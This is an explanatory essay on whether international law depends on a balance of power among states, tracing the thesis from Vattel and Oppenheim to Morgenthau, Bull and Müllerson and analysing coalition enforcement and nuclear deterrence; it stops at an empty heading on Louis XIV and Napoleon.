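# Does international law require a balance of power among states?

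## The claim and how law works between states without a common enforcer

International law is the body of rules that states treat as binding in their dealings with one another. Among other things, it determines where a country's waters end, how governments must treat foreign diplomats and prisoners of war, and when a state may use force. An old thesis holds that these rules can bind states only while there is a balance of power, meaning that no state is strong enough to defy all the others. The jurist Lassa Oppenheim stated the best-known version of this thesis in 1905.

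*The Balance of Power in International Law* (1979), a history of the idea, finds that most modern international lawyers consider the balance of power obsolete, and a matter of policy or cynical power politics rather than law. Many earlier jurists considered it part of the law of nations or a precondition for that law, though some of their contemporaries thought it an obstacle to any legal order based on something better than force. The claim that international law requires a balance of power still has defenders. An essay in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs* calls a world of several great powers a "necessary, though not sufficient, condition" for international law to exist.

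If the thesis holds, a treaty stops constraining a rising state when the other parties most need it to, and governments that care about law should attend to the distribution of power before the drafting of treaties. If the thesis is wrong, governments can hope to bind a state by law before it becomes more powerful than they are. The question has become practical again because artificial intelligence might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets it get its way against all others and keep that position.

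### Treaties and custom

Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, lists the sources of international law. Malcolm Shaw's textbook *International Law* describes the list as the statement most widely recognised as authoritative. The two sources that matter here are treaties and custom. A treaty is an agreement between states and binds the states that join it. Custom, which the article describes as "a general practice accepted as law", binds states generally, even if they have signed nothing.

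The second half of that phrase distinguishes customary law from habit. Warships have long saluted one another at sea, but nobody supposes that a captain who omits the salute has broken the law. Governments have also long left foreign ambassadors at liberty, believing that the law obliges them to. That belief turned the habit into customary law well before a 1961 treaty wrote the rule down.

Neither source comes from a parliament. James Crawford's *Sources of International Law* highlights how decentralised this lawmaking is, and Wilson (2009), in *The English School's approach to international law*, gives a reason for it. (The English School is a group of mostly British scholars who study states as members of a society with its own rules.) States do not trust one another to legislate for them, because they cannot count on other states to share their outlook, so the law changes only by consent.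 This makes change slow, since a few states that benefit from an old rule can delay a new one for years.

Consent is linked to sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing, however much they differ in power or other respects. Luxembourg and the United States can each refuse to sign a treaty, and the treaty does not bind a state that refuses.

### What makes states comply

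Within a country, bailiffs and police can enforce a court's judgment, but states have no common equivalent. According to Wilson, they also lack a common legislature, an agency that enforces the rules, and a court before which one state can bring another against its will. The United Nations Security Council comes nearest to an enforcer because it can order sanctions and authorise force, but each of its five permanent members can veto such measures. The Council therefore cannot use them against any of the five, or against a state that one of them chooses to shield.

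States use the International Court of Justice on terms they have agreed to. According to the United Nations, all 193 of its member states are parties to the court's Statute, but being a party does not in itself expose a state to a lawsuit. Under Article 36 of the Statute, the court can hear a case if the states concerned refer it, if a treaty between them provides for it, or if both have declared in advance that they accept the court's jurisdiction as compulsory. Such a declaration applies only towards other states that have accepted the same obligation. Iceland filed one in February 2026, and Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, puts the number of accepting states at seventy-five, which leaves 118 United Nations members outside the arrangement. States can also leave it, and the United Nations register of declarations lists Brazil, Bolivia, Colombia and El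 Salvador among those whose acceptance has ended or expired.

The court also relies on states to carry out its rulings. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, describes a change to the court's rules that lets the judges order a report on whether a state has obeyed their interim orders, and then publish it. The blog suggests this could help with the court's "growing compliance crisis". The change relies on publicity, which is nearly the strongest tool the judges have.

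States therefore rely on other means, the most direct of which is self-help, in which the injured state or its allies enforce the right. If one country closes its ports to another's ships in breach of a treaty, the second may suspend some obligation of its own in return, persuade its allies to do the same and, if the wrong amounts to an armed attack, fight. Hedley Bull, the best-known theorist of the English School, considered this the main difference between international law and law inside a state, which a government backs with force. A right that its holder must enforce is only about as secure as the holder and its allies are strong, and the argument that international law requires a balance of power starts from this weakness.

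Reciprocity is less visible and accounts for more everyday compliance. A government keeps a rule so that other governments will keep it in return. For example, it leaves foreign diplomats alone partly because it has its own diplomats abroad.

Reputation also gives states a reason to follow the law. C. A. W. Manning, an older member of the same school, wrote that a state acts before "a cloud of witnesses", meaning the various groups whose good opinion it has some reason to want. Even states that break a rule usually offer a legal excuse, as Wilson points out, and they dislike being known as lawbreakers. Because reputation works without military force, it might restrain strong states as well as weak ones, but only under two conditions. The offender must want something from the witnesses, since a state that needs nobody's cooperation can tolerate a bad reputation. The witnesses must also care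 about breaches, and Manning came to believe in the 1960s and 1970s that their reactions were becoming less effective.

### Two meanings of "balance of power"

Balance of power, in the sense that the thesis requires, is a distribution of power in which no state can impose its will on all the others. It does not mean that states are equally strong. *Balance of Power*, an 1823 article in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, criticises people who thought it did and who dismissed the idea as unattainable because nobody could make states equal or keep them so. On the article's account, a balance requires only that some other state, or a league of states, be able to counteract what the strongest might attempt.

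"Balance of power" also names the policy of preserving such a distribution, usually through vigilance, alliances and, as a last resort, war. According to the 1823 article, states may go to war against a neighbour that grows by encroaching on others, but if it grows through good laws and its own resources, they have cause only to watch it and strengthen their alliances. Campbell and Burns, in a reference article on the subject, attribute much of the phrase's vagueness to writers using it simultaneously for a condition that international life naturally tends towards and one that statesmen have a duty to protect.

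Anyone who confuses the two meanings of "balance of power", a distribution of power and a policy of preserving it, will misjudge the thesis. Bull called the balance an "essential condition" of international law but thought it paradoxical that the actions needed to preserve it often violate that law. *Hedley Bull's paradox of the balance of power* (2007) argues that this is instead a normative problem about how to regulate power among states. Separating the distribution from the policy resolves much of the puzzle. Law may well need a certain distribution of power and still forbid some of the ways in which states try to preserve it. A person can therefore accept the thesis and still condemn a particular war that a government fought in the name of the balance.

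### Leading states and dominant states

Suppose six states lie around an inland sea. Norland has forty warships, and its five neighbours have ten each. All six have signed a treaty that limits how much herring each may catch, but Norland starts to take double its share.

No single neighbour can do anything about it by force. But all five together have fifty ships, and they grow the grain that Norland eats. They can escort its boats off the fishing grounds and close their markets, leaving Norland worse off than if it had kept to its quota. Norland is a leading state, meaning that it is the strongest by a wide margin but the others together can still do it serious harm.

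Suppose Norland now builds a new kind of ship that can sink the old kind without loss, and learns to grow its own grain. It has become a dominant state, one that no combination of the others can check. The treaty is unchanged and the same act would still breach it, but the neighbours can no longer punish Norland for it. The grain matters as much as the ships. If Norland commanded the sea but still depended on its neighbours for food, they could put pressure on it by withholding that food, and it would remain a leading state rather than a dominant one.

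Friedrich Gentz, a political writer of the Napoleonic period whose maxims the 1823 *Balance of Power* quotes, set the same limit: no state must become able "to coerce all the rest put together". He added that for a balance to last without constant danger, any majority of the other members, if not a single one of them, should be able to coerce an offender. Norland with its forty old ships passes the first test but fails the second, since three neighbours can raise only thirty. A balance exists around that sea, but it depends on nearly all the neighbours acting together.

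Much writing on international politics uses the word hegemony for both conditions, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. Suppose a leading state has kept its treaties for fifty years. It may have done so out of respect for law or out of fear of what the other states could do together, and the record alone does not show how it would behave without that fear.

A balance of power might support law in several ways. States can form a coalition to punish an offender that its victim is too weak to punish alone. Reciprocity gives each state a reason to keep the rules as long as the others can withhold something it values. And where states need one another's consent to make new law, they have to bargain over its content, so none can dictate it. Dominance by one state threatens all three mechanisms, though perhaps not equally.

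### Three versions of the claim

People who say that law "requires" a balance may mean any of three things, and evidence against one of them can leave another untouched.

The boldest version of the claim, the existence claim, is that there is no international law at all without a balance of power. This version can become true by definition. If "law" means rules that somebody can enforce against every state, then law cannot exist alongside a dominant state, and no fact could show otherwise. The claim has content only if we look for law in what states do, that is, in whether they conclude treaties, frame their complaints as breaches of rules, and settle disputes by reference to those rules. It would then fail if independent states kept doing these things while one of them was dominant. Two of Norland's neighbours might keep to a border treaty with each other for the same reasons as before,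 whatever Norland did about herring. Norland might even enforce the treaty for them. The essay in Russia in Global Affairs suggests the likely reply, that a world with a single dominant centre is an imperial system, so its rules are those of an empire. This reply is strong if the neighbours have in effect become provinces, but much weaker if they still run their own affairs and make treaties that Norland did not write.

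Bull was more cautious. In a passage that Wilson quotes, he held that states can maintain respect for the rules only if "power, and the will to use it" are spread widely enough for them to uphold at least some of their rights. Little (2014), in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society*, finds the same idea throughout Bull's main book, where the balance helps create the conditions in which the other institutions of international order can work. This points towards the effectiveness claim that without a balance the law exists but does not restrain the dominant state.

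A dominant state would provide strong evidence against the claim if, more than once, it gave up something it valued because a rule required it to, at a time when no other state could have punished it for refusing. The pressure to comply could come from its own judges, its voters or the conscience of its officials, since the claim is that law cannot be effective without a balance of power. Obedience alone would not refute the claim. Bull himself warned that states conform to most rules most of the time out of habit, under pressure, or because the rule suits them, and a dominant state too will keep the rules that suit it. Breaches by a leading state prove little either way, because the thesis does not say that a balance is enough to make law effective.

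The equality claim is a weaker one: law may survive dominance, and may even restrain the dominant state somewhat, but it will stop applying to all states alike. The dominant state will judge others under rules from which it has exempted itself, or will obtain rights that no other state has. A dominant state that accepted the same duties and courts as its neighbours, lost cases there and complied would be strong evidence against this claim. Finding that strong states enjoy privileges would not be enough to confirm it, because legal privilege can also arise under a balance. Five states took permanent seats and vetoes in the Security Council in 1945, when there was more than one great power. If the equality claim is right, the strongest state's privileges should grow as the power of the others to check it declines. If those privileges were just as large in periods of balance, something other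 than the balance would have to explain whatever equality the law has achieved.

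## Who made the claim and what they wrote

### Distrust of a predominant power

Oppenheim's claim rests on a distrust of dominant states that is much older than the claim. François Fénelon, the French archbishop who tutored a grandson of Louis XIV, warned against expecting a state stronger than all the others to remain moderate. He thought an exceptional king might show restraint, but that it would not outlast his reign. In the essay *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), David Hume found the same caution among the ancients. Hiero, the ruler of Syracuse, sent help to Carthage even though he was an ally of Rome. Hume quotes with approval the historian Polybius's explanation that no state should grow so strong that its neighbours cannot defend their rights against it.

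Hume comes close to Oppenheim's thesis when he mentions rights. But he was concerned with the safety and independence of states, and he did not hold that the law of nations would lapse if one state became dominant.

The Peace of Utrecht (1713), which came between Fénelon and Hume, was a set of treaties that helped end the War of the Spanish Succession. The other powers had feared that one king would come to rule both France and Spain. To prevent this, the French princes gave up their claims to the Spanish throne, and the Spanish king gave up his claim to the French one. *The Balance of Power in International Law* notes that the documents recording these renunciations refer repeatedly to balance and equilibrium. Müllerson (2016), in *Putting Anarchy in Order*, quotes the settlement's aim of a peace resting on a "just equilibrium of power", which the parties considered "the best and most solid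 basis of mutual friendship". The Mutiny Act, the yearly statute under which Britain kept an army, also mentioned the balance of power from 1726 to 1867.

States therefore thought the balance important enough to write into law, but this does not show that they thought law depended on it. At Utrecht, if anything, the balance depended on law, since the parties relied on legal promises to preserve it.

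### Vattel on rising powers

Emer de Vattel, a Swiss diplomat in the service of Saxony, gave the classic legal account of the balance of power in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He wrote that resident ministers and perpetual negotiations had made Europe "a kind of republic", whose independent members unite to maintain order and liberty. In his account, this led to the policy of the balance, which §47 defines as an arrangement in which no ruler is able "absolutely to predominate, and prescribe laws to the others". The definition does not require states to be equally strong. Vattel thought that nobody could make them equal without injustice and violence, and that commerce, industry and military skill would soon make them unequal again.

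Vattel finds it harder to say whether states may attack a neighbour simply because it is becoming too strong. A state that grows through good government, inheritance or free election wrongs nobody, so growth "alone and of itself" gives no right to make war. War requires an injury, done or threatened, and a state threatens injury only if it has both the power and the will to do harm. But because states that can oppress with impunity so often want to, Vattel lets their neighbours treat the first signs of that will as sufficient proof. If a rising state has shown itself unjust, greedy or ambitious, its neighbours may demand guarantees and go to war if it hesitates to give them.

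Vattel borrows an expression from geometry to describe how much evidence states need to act against a danger. The right to prevent it is "in a compound ratio" of its probability and the size of the evil, meaning that the right grows with the product of the two. A small chance of losing its independence may thus entitle a state to take measures that a large chance of losing a trading post would not. He compares a state in this position to a traveller in a forest who need not wait for a stranger to fire the musket levelled at him.

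Vattel adds two rules that make the conflict between law and safety rarer. First, if a formidable state commits "the least injustice", every other state may join the victim and reduce the offender's power. He thought that perhaps no state had ever grown much stronger without giving others this reason to act. Second, even if a strong neighbour has done nothing wrong, states may always form alliances against it and grant one another trading advantages that they refuse it.

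Vattel's main example shows a weakness in his formula, which relies on governments to estimate the probability of their own ruin and does not correct for their bias. He argues that the powers of Europe would have been right to stop Louis XIV from inheriting Spain. The Spanish king instead left his throne to Louis's grandson, the powers fought to keep the grandson out as well, and Vattel concedes that their policy later proved "too suspicious".

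Vattel seems not to have believed that law itself depends on the balance of power. He founded his system on a natural law of nations that binds states with an obligation "wholly independent of their will", so a dominant state would remain as bound as any other. He also made the policy of the balance subject to law, which forbids some wars that would preserve it. In his passages on the balance, the dangers he attributed to a predominant power were to the liberty of Europe and the peace of that power's neighbours.

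Vattel did, however, share Oppenheim's expectation of how a dominant power behaves. Predominant powers, he wrote, seldom fail to molest and oppress their neighbours when they can do it with impunity. Elsewhere he observes that proud governments are hardly satisfied by even the humblest concessions from weak states that have offended them, but show moderation towards states that would be dangerous to punish. That remark supports the equality claim, that law stops applying to all states alike, and the expectation of oppression fits the effectiveness claim, that law fails to restrain a dominant state. Neither supports the existence claim. *Vattel, the Balance of Power, and the Moral Justification of War* (2021), a book chapter, adds that the balance hardly figures in his large book and that he doubted whether it limits war, since fighting to preserve it makes war a regular instrument of policy.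 The little space he gave the balance suggests that he did not think the law of nations depended on it.

### Jurists who thought the balance an obstacle

Alfred Vagts and Detlev Vagts, the father and son who wrote *The Balance of Power in International Law*, collected many objections to the balance of power from the century and a half between Vattel and Oppenheim. In the same year as Vattel's book, Johann von Justi, an apologist for Frederick the Great of Prussia, called the European balance a chimera. He thought it expressed envy and was not a stable basis for peace. Prussia was then at war with a coalition of its neighbours, so Justi had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Immanuel Kant, who had no such interest, likened the balance in 1793 to a house that its architect had built in such perfect equilibrium that it fell down when a sparrow settled on it.

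Nineteenth-century lawyers objected more to what governments did in the name of the balance. The American jurist Henry Wheaton criticised governments that forcibly interfered in other states because of "a supposed contingent danger". He found no definite legal principle behind these interventions and concluded that such questions belonged to politics. Pasquale Fiore complained that balance-of-power politics hurt small countries, and gave Italy's loss of Nice and Savoy to France as an example. His French translator replied in a footnote that this complaint was ungracious from an Italian, since France had made Italian unity possible. The Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo condemned European interventions in Latin America, including the French expedition to Mexico, which France had defended partly by appeal to the balance. He accepted, however, that some interventions within Europe had done good.

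Most of these objections are to the policy of preserving a balance, so they do not refute Oppenheim's thesis about the distribution of power. Kant's example of the sparrow is a more serious problem for that thesis. If law needs a distribution of power that any accident can upset, law is fragile too, and a government that wants it to last should look for a better support. But Oppenheim's position was roughly that the balance, even if unreliable, is the only support available.

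### Oppenheim's first moral

Lassa Oppenheim (1858–1919) was a law professor at Basel before he moved to London and later took the chair of international law at Cambridge. He wrote his treatise *International Law* (1905) for beginners, remarking in the preface that most people in Britain interested in the subject had no legal training. His claim about the balance of power is in §51, at the end of a historical survey from the ancient Jews to the outbreak of the Russo-Japanese War. Oppenheim draws five "morals" from this history in a little over two pages.

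Oppenheim's first moral, which he calls the principal one, is that a law of nations cannot exist without "an equilibrium, a balance of power" among its members. If states cannot restrain each other, he writes, "no rules of law will have any force". He reasons that there is not, and never can be, a central political authority above sovereign states to enforce the rules, and that an over-powerful state will naturally follow its own discretion and break the law. He concludes that a balance must prevent any state from becoming "omnipotent", which makes it plain that he meant a dominant state and not merely a leading one. He cites the times of Louis XIV and Napoleon as proof, in a single sentence that does not say which rules either ruler broke.

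Oppenheim begins with whether law exists, moves to whether it has force, and ends with disobedience. But a state can disobey only a law that exists, so his reasons support the effectiveness claim better than the existence claim. They also do not show that no rules will have *any* force, because he does not explain why rules between two of the weaker states, like the border treaty between Norland's neighbours, should fail as well.

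Readers who quote the first moral usually omit the other four, though two of them affect its meaning. The second is that international law can develop only when governments act on real interests of state, not on the interests of dynasties or the "legitimacy" of old ruling houses. The third is that nobody can stop large nations from forming their own states, so governments should focus on securing equal treatment for minorities. The fourth is that legal progress takes time. Eternal peace would require, among other things, that nations of the same strength shared the whole earth, which "will never be realised so far as we can see". Oppenheim thus expected states to remain unequal, so he cannot have meant equality by equilibrium.

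Oppenheim's fifth moral is that the growth of international law depends chiefly on public morality and economic interests. Because these factors are "eternal", he considers that "immeasurable progress is guaranteed". This optimism is surprising after his warning about omnipotent states. The two views may be compatible if the balance of power gives the law its force while morality and economic interests determine how far it develops. But if those factors are strong enough to guarantee progress, they might also restrain a state that no coalition could defeat, and Oppenheim does not say why they would not.

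A second complication in Oppenheim's own survey is that a balance among the great powers did little for smaller states when those powers agreed with one another. The Congress of Vienna created a new balance in 1815, and three years later the great powers solemnly recognised the law of nations as the basis of their relations. Yet all of them except England then constantly intervened in the affairs of smaller states to protect old dynasties, with what Oppenheim calls "a dangerous neglect" of the law on intervention. This does not contradict his first moral, in which he claims that a balance is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

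Walter Alison Phillips brought Oppenheim's first moral to a wider public in his 1910 article on the balance of power for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He endorsed the moral but went further, calling the capacity of the powers to check one another "the only sanction" behind international law, whereas Oppenheim's fifth moral had allowed for other sanctions.

### Later editions and the League of Nations

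The second edition of the treatise, published in 1912, repeats the claim. According to *The Balance of Power in International Law*, Oppenheim added that the balance is a principle of politics, not of law. This answers Wheaton's objection without giving up the thesis. If the balance is a condition the law depends on, not one of its rules, a state that becomes over-powerful through peaceful growth breaks no law, even though it removes something the law needs. British governments later took a compatible view of treaties. As the judge Arnold McNair recorded in 1961, they did not accept that a change in the balance of power releases a state from its obligations.

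The statement disappears from later editions, as the political theorist Hans Morgenthau noted in a footnote. The first volume of the third edition came out in 1920, after Oppenheim's death, and other British lawyers updated the treatise from then on, so the omission doesn't show that he had changed his mind. An editor in the 1920s had reason to find the passage embarrassing, because opinion had turned against the balance of power. Woodrow Wilson had called for "not a balance of power, but a community of power", and the Norwegian historian Christian Lange described the catastrophe of 1914 as the logical result of the policy of equilibrium.

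Better evidence of Oppenheim's later views comes from three lectures he gave in 1918, published as *The League of Nations and its Problems* (1919). He still rejected any central authority above the sovereign states, and he thought plans for a world government with its own army and navy could not be realised in his day. According to James Brown Scott, the American lawyer who introduced Oppenheim's *The Future of International Law* (1921), Oppenheim proposed that members of the League pledge to unite their economic, military and naval forces against any state that resorted to arms without first submitting its dispute to an international court or a council of conciliation.

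Such a pledge organises in advance the check that the balance was supposed to provide. It works only if the members who honour it are together stronger than the offender, so the League that Oppenheim wanted would have been as ineffective against a dominant state as the law of 1905. He ended the lectures by asking whether members could be expected to keep their engagements when great interests were at stake. In the preface he wrote that Germany's lawlessness had not destroyed the legal progress made at the two pre-war Hague peace conferences, "provided only that she should be utterly defeated". That condition keeps the old premise, because the law's recovery still depended on other states being able to defeat the strong state that had broken it.

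The lectures place more weight on a community of interests among states than on a balance of power. Oppenheim explains that antiquity had no international law in the modern sense because its independent states had too little contact and too few common views to need one. He says modern international law developed when European states came to trade with one another and share a religion and moral principles. He cites a Latin maxim, which he translates as "where there is a community of interests there must be law". As a foundation for international law, a community of interests might outlast a balance of power.

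### Why a positivist needed a political condition

Oppenheim was a positivist. He held that international law consists of what states have consented to, by treaty or by custom, and he refused to derive it from justice or reason. In his 1905 preface he promised to present the law "as it is, not as it ought to be", and in the 1912 edition of *International Law* he wrote that "a Law of Nature does not exist". It seems odd that he made all international law depend on how power is distributed among states, since he was so determined to keep law apart from morals and politics.

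The contrast with Vattel makes this somewhat less odd. Vattel's natural law binds a conqueror even if every state has given up resisting. A positivist can't fall back on natural law, and rules that states make by consent can lapse when states stop treating them as binding.

In the opening chapter of *International Law*, Oppenheim sets three conditions for the existence of law: a community, rules of conduct within it, and the community's common consent that external power shall enforce those rules. Since no government stands above the states, the external power has to come from other states. If all the other states together cannot coerce a state, no external power can enforce the rules against it, and one might conclude that the rules are no longer law for that state. This would supply the step missing in §51 between saying that law lacks force and saying that it does not exist.

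This definition of law would by itself imply the existence claim, so the histories of Louis XIV and Napoleon could only illustrate it. Even on this definition, the weaker states would still be exposed to external power, so law could continue among them. Oppenheim himself used a looser test. In *The Future of International Law*, first published in German in 1911, he speaks of law wherever a society has rules that people regard as compulsory for its members, even if nobody in it stands above anybody else. By that test, a rule remains law when a dominant state disobeys it, as long as states in general still consider it binding.

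In *Legal Positivism as Normative Politics* (2002), Benedict Kingsbury, an international lawyer at New York University, argues instead that Oppenheim chose positivism for moral and political reasons. Oppenheim thought the best way to promote peace, order and the legal control of violence was through a body of rules that states had accepted and that lawyers could identify without first agreeing about justice. Keeping politics out of legal reasoning was therefore itself a political decision, and it could succeed only in suitable political conditions. In the 2004 version of the paper, Kingsbury names three things that Oppenheim believed international law needed and wanted his readers to promote: a society of states, a balance of power between them, and a commitment to positivism.

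On this interpretation, §51 is advice as much as description. Kingsbury also words the claim more mildly than Oppenheim does. He says that law needs a society of states to exist and a balance of power to be "durable". This version is easier to defend and fits the later lectures well, but it is less clearly what Oppenheim wrote in 1905. Kingsbury grants that how far Oppenheim consciously held such a theory "remains speculative".

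### Morgenthau, Bull and Müllerson

Hans Morgenthau, who practised law in Germany before he became the leading American theorist of power politics, revived the claim when most lawyers had dropped it. In a 1940 article on positivism and international law, and again in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he argued that international law depends on the interests states have in common and the distribution of power among them. He held that there is no international law where both a community of interest and a balance of power are missing. *The Balance of Power in International Law* cites the 1967 edition of his book as a late example of a writer still treating the balance as a prerequisite.

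Morgenthau's formula is weaker than Oppenheim's first moral, which holds that there is no law without a balance, because it allows for law wherever states have common interests. Even a dominant state wants its letters delivered and its ambassadors unharmed, so it may keep the rules on post and diplomacy. But without a balance, it has no reason to keep rules that harm its interests more than they serve them, such as a ban on taking a neighbour's territory. Morgenthau therefore drops the existence claim for much of the law but keeps the effectiveness claim for the part where restraint matters most. Unlike Oppenheim's moral, his formula also raises the factual question of how much international law rests on common interest.

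In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the English School theorist Hedley Bull adopted Vattel's definition of the balance of power and identified three functions that the balance has served. It has prevented conquest from turning the whole system into a universal empire, protected weaker states in particular regions from absorption by a strong neighbour, and provided the conditions in which diplomacy, international law and the other institutions of order can operate. Bull included law because many of its rules work by reciprocity, and a preponderant state can ignore such rules without fearing that others will do the same to it.

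Bull's first function gives the most plausible version of the claim that international law cannot exist without a balance of power. If one state annexed all the others, there would be no law between states because there would be no separate states. Oppenheim noted something similar about Rome, whose detailed rules for dealing with foreigners were all Roman law. But a state can be dominant without annexing any others, and in that case Bull's argument about reciprocity shows only that certain rules would stop restraining it.

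Rein Müllerson, a former president of the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, restated the claim in 2016. He calls a world of several great powers necessary but not sufficient for international law. Müllerson quotes Oppenheim's first moral and, like Oppenheim, alternates between a stronger and a weaker version of it. He writes that international law "cannot exist" in a system with one dominant centre, but also that it "does not work well" in a world with unipolar tendencies, especially in its most politically sensitive areas. His remedy goes beyond Oppenheim's. A balance may arise by itself as states rise and decline, but he also wants the great powers to form a concert, an agreement to manage their rivalry that all of them accept as legitimate. He concedes that the sovereign equality of states may suffer, but he expects small states to gain because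 they could turn to one great power for support against another.

The essay is partisan. Müllerson blames Washington and the expansion of NATO for the law's troubles, and he responds to American complaints about Russia's conduct in Ukraine in 2014 mainly by recalling American invasions. The legal scholar Nico Krisch objects to the general argument that international law needs a balance of power, because powerful states have often found the law too useful to discard. Müllerson's evidence is also limited, whatever his politics, because it comes from the years after the Cold War, when by his own account China, Russia and other rising powers soon began to counterbalance the United States. The conduct of a leading state that others can counterbalance cannot settle what international law would be worth under the omnipotent state that Oppenheim feared.

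## Enforcement by coalition and what it costs the law

Oppenheim argued that states must be able to "keep one another in check", but he did not explain how a breach of the law leads them to do so. His argument implies that when a strong state breaks a rule, other states agree that it has done so, see a danger to themselves, and combine against it with enough strength to make it back down. A government that expects this response will usually keep the rule, so when the mechanism works best there is often no breach or coalition to observe.

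Something close to the full sequence happened in 1878. Russia had defeated Turkey and imposed the peace of San Stefano, which, according to Oppenheim's *International Law*, would practically have done away with Turkey in Europe. Britain objected that Russia could not rewrite the general settlement of 1856 without the other powers that had signed it, and sent warships towards Constantinople. Austria-Hungary objected too. Russia agreed to a congress in Berlin, which cut back its gains without a war between great powers. But Britain and Austria-Hungary also gained from enforcing the settlement. Austria-Hungary received the administration of Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Britain obtained Cyprus from Turkey, the state it was protecting.

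*The Continuing Influence of Kelsen on the General Perception of the Discipline* (Carty, 1998) recounts an old dispute over whether such action counts as law enforcement. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen regarded reprisals and war as the sanctions of international law, although he admitted that states judge their own cause when they apply them. Hedley Bull replied that Kelsen pictured war as a contest between law-breakers and law-enforcers and ignored the possibility that the law-breakers might be stronger. The French thinker Raymond Aron doubted that soldiers and diplomats ever see themselves as carrying out a court's judgments. He thought the Korean War, which an American-led coalition fought with the authority of the United Nations, looked much more like a classical war than a police action, and he expected such wars to end in a compromise that reflects the balance of forces. The fighting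 in Korea did stop in 1953 near the line where it had started, which was roughly what the law required, but the line would have been further south if the coalition had been weaker, even though South Korea's legal rights would have been the same.

### How strong the coalition must be

Suppose the strongest state holds a share *p* of all the power in the system, which leaves 1 − *p* for the others. If a fraction *q* of that remaining power joins against it, the coalition has *q*(1 − *p*). The coalition is the stronger side only if

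*q*(1 − *p*) > *p*, or, rearranged, *p* < *q*/(1 + *q*).

| Fraction of the others' power that joins (*q*) | Share below which the strongest state is weaker than the coalition |
|---|---|
| All of it (1) | 50% |
| Half (0.5) | 33% |
| A quarter (0.25) | 20% |

A state with 35 per cent of the world's power is not dominant, because the other states together have 65 per cent. But if states with only half of that 65 per cent join a coalition against it, the coalition has 32.5 per cent and loses. A leading state can therefore behave like a dominant one for years if the others do not act together.

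Norland had forty of the ninety warships on its sea, so its neighbours needed more than four-fifths of their fifty ships to outnumber it.

States that side with the offender lower the threshold. If half of the others' power joins the coalition and a quarter joins the strong state, the two contributions partly cancel, and the threshold is again 20 per cent. Distance also lowers it, because a coalition that can bring only half its strength to the fighting is only as effective as one half its size.

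All this treats power as a single quantity and assumes that only victory matters. But a government may also obey the law to avoid a war that it would win only with heavy losses. It will compare its gain from a breach with the losses it would suffer against a coalition, multiplied by the chance that one forms. If those losses would be ten times the gain, a one-in-ten chance of facing a coalition would cancel the gain. Even an unlikely coalition might therefore deter a small breach, but a small breach also gives other states little reason to fight. Coalitions are better suited to preventing the conquest of a country than to protecting a fishing quota or the rights of foreign merchants.

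### Why states stay out

Suppose Norland had only twenty-four warships. Any three of its five neighbours, with thirty between them, could then make it respect the herring treaty. All five would benefit, including the two that stayed in port, so each would have a reason to free-ride by staying in port and hoping that three others go. If three of the five did this, the other two would have only twenty warships, too few to enforce the treaty.

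If Norland has forty ships, its neighbours must all join the coalition to stop it, so none of them can stay out and still expect the coalition to succeed. But Norland then needs to buy off only one of them, perhaps with a larger share of the herring. As the offender grows stronger, free-riding becomes harder and bribery becomes more effective.

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, describe several more obstacles. States far from the danger leave the work to those nearby. States close to it may submit to a mild form of control because the alternative is destruction. Governments can also be unsure which power to fear, since several may be expanding at once and weakening one may clear the way for another. Victoria Hui, a contributor to the book, emphasises that ambitious states deliberately exploit these difficulties. They reward some potential opponents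 for staying neutral, and in the rest they bribe officials or play factions off against each other.

Some states join the stronger side for a share of the winnings, which the political scientist Randall Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) disputes the view of Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, that one state's excessive accumulation of power "elicits the opposition of others". Waltz may well be right, but Oppenheim's mechanism requires enough opposition at the same time and on the same side.

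Game theorists have asked whether self-interest alone could produce that much. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) distinguish two kinds of stability among states with no authority above them. Under system stability, no state risks losing its sovereignty, and under resource stability, the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies do better than others. In their chapter *System stability and the balance of power*, they conclude that both are possible. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) use a game in which states pursue a single resource that also wins wars, and no outsider enforces their agreements. They find at least one world, "albeit an abstract one", in which anarchy yields stability.

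Some of the intuition comes from a case with three states that hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of all power. The first two could destroy the third and divide its power. But if the first took more than ten of those 25 points, it would hold over half of all power and could then destroy the second. The second state therefore has a selfish reason to protect the third, even if it does not care about the law.

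These results show that a balance can sustain itself, but not that it usually will, so they fall short of what Oppenheim needs. Both kinds of stability also differ from legality. Under system stability, states might seize provinces from one another every few years, as long as none of them disappeared. Resource stability comes closer to a ban on conquest, but it does not determine how governments treat envoys, traders and prisoners.

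### Nuclear weapons as a second check

A weak state that has nuclear weapons may not need a coalition. It cannot defeat a much stronger attacker, but it can inflict more damage than any victory would be worth. To do so, it needs a secure arsenal, meaning that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to strike back.

A small number of surviving warheads can be enough to deter an attack. If a state has 200 warheads, and an attacker destroys 95 per cent of them on the ground and then intercepts four-fifths of those launched in response, ten survive and two get through. Few disputes are worth the loss of two cities, so an attacker would need to be sure in advance that its strike and missile defences would work almost perfectly.

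A secure nuclear arsenal can check a stronger state without a coalition. A state might hold 70 per cent of the world's conventional military power, well above every threshold in the table, and still be unable to impose its will on a rival with such an arsenal. By the definition used here, it would not be dominant, and a balance of power would exist.

Nuclear deterrence is also a narrower check. A government can believably threaten to destroy cities if it faces conquest, but hardly over a breach of a trade agreement. Nuclear weapons therefore support the rule against conquest for the states that have them and for the allies they convincingly promise to defend. Other states still depend on coalitions, which an offender's own nuclear weapons can deter. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO members have sent Ukraine weapons but have not sent armies, largely because they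 fear a nuclear war, although the law would have allowed them to fight in its defence.

An arsenal can also become vulnerable to a first strike. Some two decades after the Cold War, Monteiro wrote in *Unrest Assured* that the United States had a military ten times as powerful as any other. He thought it even had a chance of a "splendid" first strike on Russia, one that would destroy the Russian arsenal before Russia could use it. As the example of the 200 warheads shows, a chance is not enough to act on. But if better sensors or artificial intelligence made success nearly certain, the check would disappear even though the warheads remained.

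### Louis XIV and Napoleon

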